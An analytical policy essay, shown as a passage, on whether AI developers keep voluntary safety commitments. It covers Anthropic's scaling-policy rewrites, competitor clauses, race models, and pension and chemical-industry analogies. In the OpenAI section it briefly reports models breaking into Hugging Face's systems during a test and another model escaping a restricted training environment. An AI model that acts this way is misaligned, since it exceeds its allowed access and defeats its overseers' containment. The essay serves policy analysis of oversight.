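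These features tend to occur together, and the available cases are too few to separate their effects. A promise that costs little to keep is often also easy to define, date and check, while a promise to pause depends on uncertain tests of a future model. The companies will probably meet most of the accord's December and January deadlines, because hiring an auditor and writing standards cost them little. A company's response to an auditor finding a serious fault shortly before a major release would be more informative, but the accord has no deadline for that.

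## What happened to AI safety commitments when they became costly?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development if its safeguards were not ready. It had raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month, so it was not short of money, but it worried that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Two days later it refused a demand from the Pentagon, at considerable risk to its business. That August, OpenAI halted a large training run. So far, AI companies' finances don't explain much about which expensive promises they have kept and which they have abandoned.

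### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it called for stronger defenses against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

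Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that this promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then press the US government to act. This competitor clause was in a footnote.

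Anthropic also made smaller changes as it learned what the policy involved. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.

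The change of May 14, 2025, is harder to defend. Anthropic's ASL-3 security already did not have to stop theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a hostile state. After the change, it did not have to stop theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, which may well be right. But it narrowed the promise just eight days before the promise took effect with the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

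### What the 2026 rewrite changed

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay promised in only two situations | Same, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at ASL-4 | A recommendation for the whole industry | Same |
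| ASL-3 safeguards | In force from May 2025 | Kept | Kept |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals | Same, with each redaction disclosed |
| Outside review | Some expert advice | Required for the most capable models, if the public report is heavily redacted | Also when Anthropic's oversight trust asks for it |

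Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the two situations in which the company still promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

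Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most likely case, where a careless rival is close behind. It will make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it will not necessarily hold back a model to do so.

Anthropic has carried out several of its new promises. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes long sections on how its assessment might be wrong. It also set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met that goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with several months of outside attacks on its biological weapons filters.

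But these goals are not binding, and Anthropic both picks them and judges whether it has met them. In its policy, the company says only that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier because it can't reach it. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would have bound Anthropic more without burdening it much, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the goals on its roadmap.

### A threshold that became harder to cross

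Until 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company then had to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that its judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold.

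The upper threshold has changed too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. For example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows 9-fold a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

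Anthropic also made clear in July that faster research doesn't count if the overall pace of progress stays the same. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace and AI tools doubled it again, the tools would account for half of all progress, but the threshold would remain uncrossed. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not suggest. That aim is coherent, but the easier of Anthropic's two tests disappeared just as its models were getting close to it. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

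### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.

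Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Anthropic had expected other companies and officials to act once a model crossed a threshold, but ambiguous results did not persuade them, and US policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth.

The last reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it paused until it had such security while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

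This argument is about competition that Anthropic expected, rather than competition it had already faced. In version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It also said it had met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. So it gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors. The time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described usually appears when a promise becomes hard to keep, but here Anthropic anticipated the difficulty.

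Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the general form of an if-then commitment, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee. He is also married to the company's president, so his defense of the rewrite is not disinterested, but parts of it are persuasive. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the security they required in that time except by pausing, perhaps for years. That gave the company a perverse incentive to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold.

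Karnofsky also argued that promises work best when they are difficult but achievable. ASL-3 pushed many parts of the company to cooperate on making models resist misuse, which they might not have done otherwise. An unreachable target doesn't have this effect. In his view, pausing alone would also have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

### Was the promise ever binding?

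Critics of the change replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding, and that a company has not made a promise if it can rewrite it whenever it likes. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast as he sailed past the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because they believed Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous.

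Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression and wished the original policy had not given it. But he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and had always understood that a first attempt at such a policy might change completely. The published text is easier to judge than recollections of private conversations, which are hard to check, and a reader could reasonably have taken the word "pause" in it literally.

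Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and then used the competitor clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because a company that needs the clause has a reason to play down the danger of its own models. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released.

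They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they see the loss as smaller. But they now think the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will copy its retreat without also publishing reports.

The competitor clause weakens the critics' case somewhat, because the promise had been conditional since 2024, but it doesn't fully excuse Anthropic. To use the clause, the company would have had to decide that a particular rival was dangerous, lower its own safeguards and take the matter to the government. The embarrassment of doing that was part of what kept the company to its promise, and Anthropic avoided it by rewriting the policy first.

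### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

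Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, and it did not commit to announcing its decision if they didn't. Meta's framework from the same month could also make its commitments depend on other companies. It reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

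These clauses make sense for each company separately, but together they can lead companies to keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose two developers both have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 4. The first developer lowers its safeguards to 7, which is still well above the third. The second now has two rivals with weaker safeguards and lowers its own to 6, and neither developer has broken its commitments. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening.

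### What models of AI races imply

Anthropic's argument depends on what rivals would do if it paused. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of this. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s wins. Each developer gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures how much developers mind losing to one another.

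Suppose everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader's capability exceeds the next developer's by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival must accept a safety level just below s − Δ. That is worthwhile if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.8, this is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent, even though everyone would lose from a disaster.

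The original model doesn't include promises, but its rules show what effect a promise would have. In the third row of this example, a second rival is only 0.05 behind the first.

| Who promises full safety (s = 1) | Winner | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 25% | 0.25 |
| The leader alone, with one rival | The rival | Almost 80% | 0.16 |
| The leader alone, with two close rivals | The stronger rival | About 6% | 0.01 |
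| Everyone, and the promise is enforced | Leader | 100% | 1 |

When the leader has only one rival, its promise makes it lose the race but makes the world much safer, because the rival can now win while being fairly careful. The promise is disastrous when there are two close rivals, though. The stronger one no longer has to worry about the leader but still has to stay ahead of the other, so it can win only with a safety level of at most 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06.

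Anthropic's reasoning resembles the third row, and it is somewhat persuasive given that several strong developers are close together. But the model assumes that a pause has no effect on governments or on how much other developers care about safety, which are the effects Anthropic's critics hoped for. It also leaves out customers who prefer a careful supplier.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) studies promises directly. In its model, developers race in pairs and gradually copy whatever strategy does best. A developer that cuts corners moves faster by a factor of s, but with probability p it causes a disaster and loses everything. The rough payoffs below assume that s is 1.5, p is 50 percent and the prize is large enough that smaller gains and costs don't matter. They are averages over time, so finishing sooner is worth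 more.

| | Rival is safe | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Being safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cutting corners | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Both developers do better when both are safe than when both cut corners, but each gains by cutting corners whatever the other does. For a large prize, mutual safety is the better outcome when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent here. Developers tend to become safe without outside help only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between those two thresholds, they tend to race, which leaves them all worse off.

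Han and colleagues then let developers choose whether to join a safety agreement, and penalized those that joined and cheated. In this example, a penalty above 0.25 would make cheating a safe partner unprofitable. These agreements led to good outcomes across the short races they studied. Punishing all risk-taking did not do so, because when p is low, the benefits of moving quickly outweigh the danger.

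A safety promise therefore helps the company that makes it if it leads a rival to make one in return and someone punishes whichever company breaks its promise. Without both conditions, a company that keeps its promise while a rival cuts corners gains nothing. Anthropic's new clauses make its conduct depend on its rivals' conduct, but there is no penalty for breaking the clauses.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

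In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of February 27.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

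Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order, issued under a different law, while it considered the case.

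Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though doing so was costly and a competitor was ready to take the business. That same week, it gave up its promise to pause. The military limits were narrow and already part of its dealings with the Pentagon, which was publicly asking Anthropic to remove them. Anyone could therefore see whether Anthropic had given in, without relying on an uncertain test. Anthropic also benefited from keeping its promise, as Claude's phone app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within days.

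### OpenAI halts a training run

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

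OpenAI called the halt because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July, and because it had found that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Cailian Press's *OpenAI Again Announces a Pause in Frontier Training?* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On August 7, OpenAI had already stopped work on Astra that lacked tighter security.

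The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not fully halt work on Astra, which continued wherever the new controls were in place, but it had found only that the model *might* be at the critical level. This is one of the clearest cases of an if-then commitment leading a developer to stop something valuable.

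The new safeguards also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as the work it monitors, according to *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If 10,000 chips are running a model during training, monitoring it takes about 2,000 more. OpenAI wanted the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

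OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the halt would affect later ones, which limits how much OpenAI gave up. Liu also reports suspicions online that a safety pause could be good marketing, or a cover for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders cannot rule this out, although the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI an obvious reason to stop. The safeguards did not prevent another model from escaping a restricted training environment on September 20, after which OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

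### Anthropic delays its next model

In November, Anthropic delayed a model although no rule required it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next generation by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behavior, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

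Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced it, says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic was willing on this occasion, but it was under pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

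Karnofsky had doubted that any leading developer would slow down much on its own because of a policy like the original one. OpenAI's halt is some evidence against this, though it was short. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. That is reassuring about its present leaders, but it doesn't commit them to doing it again.

### Competition and financial distress

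Liu cites figures from investors showing that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. In the second quarter, the company lost about $1.84 for every dollar of revenue, or roughly $1.9 billion every two weeks. Some shareholders were disappointed that revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. The report of their complaints came out as OpenAI was explaining its training halt.

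Much of the money goes on computing power. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Spread over five years, that would be $120 billion a year, more than four times its revenue at the second-quarter rate. OpenAI can't pay for this from sales unless they grow very quickly, so it needs investors and lenders to stay confident.

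Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and by the end of July its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, which exposes it to daily pressure from shareholders who might dislike delays. Its shares rose about 7 percent when it announced its delay, and investors may have seen caution as good for business. But rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend, so the rise is weak evidence of how shareholders view delays.

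Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competition in their policies as a reason for weaker commitments, and Anthropic gave it as a main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. There is no comparable evidence that financial distress has weakened commitments, since none of the leading developers has had to choose between a costly safeguard and paying its bills. OpenAI loses far more money than it earns, but it could still raise more and could afford to leave a major training run on hold.

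Smaller companies provide only limited evidence of what might happen under financial stress. Inflection, one of the seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023, struggled to find a profitable business. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection still existed and had broken no promise, but it had stopped competing to build the most advanced models, and the people who had made its commitments worked elsewhere.

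A leading developer that ran short of cash could first save money by monitoring less of its training, and would probably not begin by announcing the end of a safety policy. Monitoring uses computing power that brings in no revenue, and outsiders can't see how much of it a company uses.

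## How far does the pension comparison fit AI companies?

Bankrupt steelmakers and airlines are an imperfect guide to AI developers that can still raise money, so any comparison has to rest on how the promises work. No cited author sets it out, but the case for treating pensions and AI safety pledges alike has five steps:

1. Both kinds of promise bring the company benefits early and costs late.
2. The company controls the terms of the promise and the measurements that show whether it is keeping it.
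3. Stress makes the promise more expensive to keep.
4. The people the promise protects cannot easily enforce it.
5. So without a backstop, both kinds of promise will tend to fail.

### Early benefits and late costs

An employer that promises a pension gets cheaper labor for decades before it has to pay. The benefit of a safety pledge is harder to measure, but research on other voluntary promises suggests that it comes early and depends little on whether the company keeps its word. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Companies got better media coverage and environmental ratings after announcing their targets. Those that missed their targets saw no significant decline in coverage, ratings or share price.

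Regulators may reward promises too. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found evidence that companies joining a voluntary US pollution program faced less scrutiny afterwards, and that they joined partly because they expected this.

The pension comparison fits AI less well on timing. A pension can take six or seven decades to earn and pay out, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. Developers also start paying for some safeguards almost immediately. The managers who made an AI promise are therefore more likely to still be in charge when it becomes expensive, so it is easier to know whom to blame.

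Workers also gave up wages for their pensions, whereas the public gives up nothing as definite in return for AI safety commitments. The closest parallel is the employees who joined Anthropic partly because they believed it would pause.

### Who controls the terms

The comparison fits best where companies assess themselves. Pension sponsors could assume interest rates and life expectancies that made their plans look better funded. AI developers set their own danger thresholds, design most of the tests and usually judge the results. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework".

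A company that controls the terms of a promise can also replace it before it falls due. Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, but when that year came, its financial statements didn't mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

Companies often stopped reporting on their emissions targets. Jiang and colleagues found that 88 companies missed their 2020 targets and another 320 never reported an outcome. Only 15 percent of the unreported targets disappeared in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of them. Some companies had switched to a more ambitious target, but where the researchers could calculate the result from published emissions, 63 percent of the companies would have missed the old one.

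Anthropic also rewrote its policy before its models reached the levels that would have triggered the hardest requirements, though it did so openly. Unlike an earned pension, a safety pledge never vests, because it mostly concerns models that don't exist yet.

### Stress without insolvency

A rich company can keep a pension promise by paying money and carry on much as before, but an AI developer that keeps a promise to pause loses time. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, it will end up three months behind, however much cash it has to pay its staff in the meantime.

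Studebaker is therefore a closer match than United Airlines, because it survived its pension plan's default and its contract let it stop paying regardless of its other assets. But Studebaker was closing a failing car factory, while Anthropic was growing fast when it dropped its promise.

Climate targets suggest that even ordinary budget decisions can put a promise at risk. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll of corporate sustainability executives in which 55 percent named capital allocation, cost or return on investment as likely reasons to change or delay their targets. AI is one of the things competing for money and electricity. Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent in 2025 as it built more AI data centers.

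When one company gets out of a promise, its rivals come under pressure to follow, as airline executives warned after United shed its pensions. The pressure is probably greater in AI. Delta's pension contributions protected Delta's workers whatever United did. But if one developer withholds a model that could help someone build a weapon, and a rival sells an equally capable one without safeguards, the first developer's caution protects the public much less. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that a voluntary safety code is only as good as its weakest link.

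Competitor clauses therefore have a justification that the airlines lacked, but they also make it easier for one company's retreat to spread to others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up many critics' reaction: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each gains by cutting corners. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, disagrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, they might prefer racing even to a slowdown that everyone joined, and would have no reason to sign an agreement.

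### Who can enforce the promise

A retiree owed a $75 monthly pension knows who owes it and can tell when a payment is missing. An AI company's safety pledge is a promise about conduct, owed to nobody in particular. It may protect billions of people, but none of them has an obvious right to demand that the company keep it.

Courts could still hold AI companies to some voluntary practices. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widely adopted voluntary practice can become the standard of reasonable care. But people normally can't sue for negligence until someone has been hurt.

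A pension shortfall eventually costs somebody money, but breaking a safety pledge will usually hurt nobody. If dropping a safeguard raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, there is still a 98 percent chance that the year will pass without one and the decision will look harmless.

The pension comparison makes AI promises look safer than they are when it comes to recovering from failure. Governments in Britain and the United States restored many lost pensions years later, but money may not repair an AI catastrophe. Congress also had a decade after Studebaker to write ERISA, and Wildeford cites a Pennsylvania dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law. Lawmakers can't count on learning this way from an AI disaster that might affect the whole world. Insurance has helped pensioners a great deal, but it would do least for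 the victims of the worst AI failures.

Reputation is the main means of enforcement left, and its record is poor. The media reported the missed emissions targets of only three of the 88 companies that failed to meet them, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did 4 to 6 percent worse than expected over about two weeks after the articles appeared. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a company may suffer more for admitting a failure than for hiding it. But AI developers get more attention than most companies with a climate target, and Anthropic's rewrite made national news.

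### Is the company learning or retreating?

The strongest objection to the comparison is that a safety policy should change as people learn more, while a pension doesn't need to. A pension of $75 a month is still the right kind of protection ten years later, but nobody in 2023 could be sure which safeguards an AI model would need in 2026.

Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic. To meet its promised security standard, the company concentrated on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller precautions against a wider range of attacks.

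This is a good argument against promising particular safeguards far in advance, but a weaker one against promising a result. Pension plans also have to adapt as actuaries revise life expectancies and trustees change investments, but ERISA still protects the earned benefit. A developer could likewise commit to a maximum level of risk and change how it stays below it. Anthropic did something like this in its old policy when it promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund note that the 2026 version removed that language, so Anthropic changed the goal as well as the methods.

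Karnofsky also complained that the old thresholds put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. Pension sponsors faced similar pressure, because a low funding ratio could trigger large contributions. Congress responded in 2006 by tightening the measurement rules while keeping the thresholds. Doing the same for AI is harder because experts don't agree on how to measure the danger.

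Jones separates three kinds of change to a climate target. A technical recalibration updates the measurements but keeps the ambition, a feasibility reset changes the target because the original assumptions no longer hold, and a strategic retreat lowers the ambition without a credible replacement. A company will prefer to call its change a recalibration or a reset. Outsiders can check that label by asking who made the decision, whether the company published its reasons and evidence, whether protection fell, and when the change came. The table applies these questions to three of Anthropic's changes.

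| Change | Who decided | Reasons and evidence | Effect on protection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every six months instead of three | Anthropic | Gave reasons and admitted one late test | Less frequent tests, but possibly better ones | After a year of experience |
| Narrower security standard, May 2025 | Anthropic | Gave reasons | Standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Eight days before it took effect |
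| End of the pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave detailed reasons, but results of a key biology trial were still to come | Kept existing safeguards, but promised less for future models | Before any pause was due |

The longer testing interval looks most like learning. The security change looks most like a retreat, even though Anthropic's argument for it was plausible. The end of the pause commitment is mixed, but closest to a feasibility reset. Karnofsky argues that changing the policy at the last moment would have sent rivals a worse signal, and an early change does give outsiders time to object. But changing early also lets companies avoid being seen to break a promise, so timing alone can't show whether a change is a retreat. A fall in protection is a better sign of one, especially if the company hasn't published evidence that the old safeguard was useless.

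Anthropic made all three decisions itself. Such changes would be easier to trust if an outsider decided them, but that would not guarantee a good result. Congress repeatedly postponed its own pension rules. Jones also recommends that companies provide a bridge between old and new measurements. Anthropic could do this by continuing to report whether its models would have crossed the AI research threshold it removed.

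### How often do companies keep promises without a backstop?

Studebaker's pensions and OpenAI's promise of computing power are well known because they went wrong. Companies that keep their promises rarely make the news, so famous cases will exaggerate how often promises fail. In the emissions study, 61 percent of companies met their targets. If 63 percent of the companies that reported no outcome missed their targets, the overall failure rate was only about 28 percent.

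But some promises were harder to keep than others. Health care and financial companies, which emit relatively little, were among the most likely to meet their targets, while materials and energy companies were the least likely. A frontier developer's promise to pause is more like an oil company's emissions target than a bank's.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program gives more detail on which promises companies keep. The industry's US trade association created it in 1989, after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, had damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt codes on safety and pollution, but a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and that the association had never expelled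 a member for falling short.

The program seems to have failed to reduce pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year. King and Lenox had already found that members improved no faster than other companies.

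It did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. This estimate is uncertain because members had more accidents than non-members before the researchers adjusted for differences between them, and another method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

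The same companies made both promises under the same program, so the difference between them is informative. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, suggest that preventing accidents paid for itself because it mostly required managers' attention and lowered insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution required expensive equipment and often brought no profit, because the law did not regulate several of the pollutants. The program still helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry began regulating itself.

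Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that the original codes set no pollution standard for auditors to check. The September 2026 accord on AI may have the same weakness.

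The American nuclear industry's program apparently worked much better. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members, regulation limited the competition between them, and a government regulator backed the program. The industry's inspectors twice passed their findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in step five. Companies often keep promises that have no backstop, but they are much less likely to once keeping them costs more than it brings in. A filter that stops customers from misusing a model is a bit like accident prevention, since it can spare the developer lawsuits and scandals. A long pause is more like cutting unregulated pollution, because the developer bears most of the cost and the public gets most of the benefit.

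## What could hold AI companies to their safety commitments?

By December 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws on frontier AI, and outside evaluators were working with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company also had a body above its managers that was supposed to put humanity's interests first. All of these resemble pension backstops, although that comparison doesn't appear in the works cited here. None yet provides the two backstops that did most to keep pension promises, vesting and money held in trust.

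### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and leave employees free to report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek to fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company includes it in the framework.

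A safety promise is enforceable only until the company removes it from its framework. An employer must generally warn workers before significantly cutting their future pension benefits, but an AI developer can wait up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and explain the change.

A developer can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Its promise to pause was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic may be able to weaken without changing the text that California enforces.

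New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's law, without the ban, so the act still lets companies choose and change their own safeguards.

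Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar. But it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how they can comply. Signing the code's safety chapter amounts to making a pause commitment backed by a regulator, because the company agrees to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own written criteria.

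The company still writes the criteria and may revise them. It must explain each revision and send the new framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the AI Act still apply to Meta. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the market.

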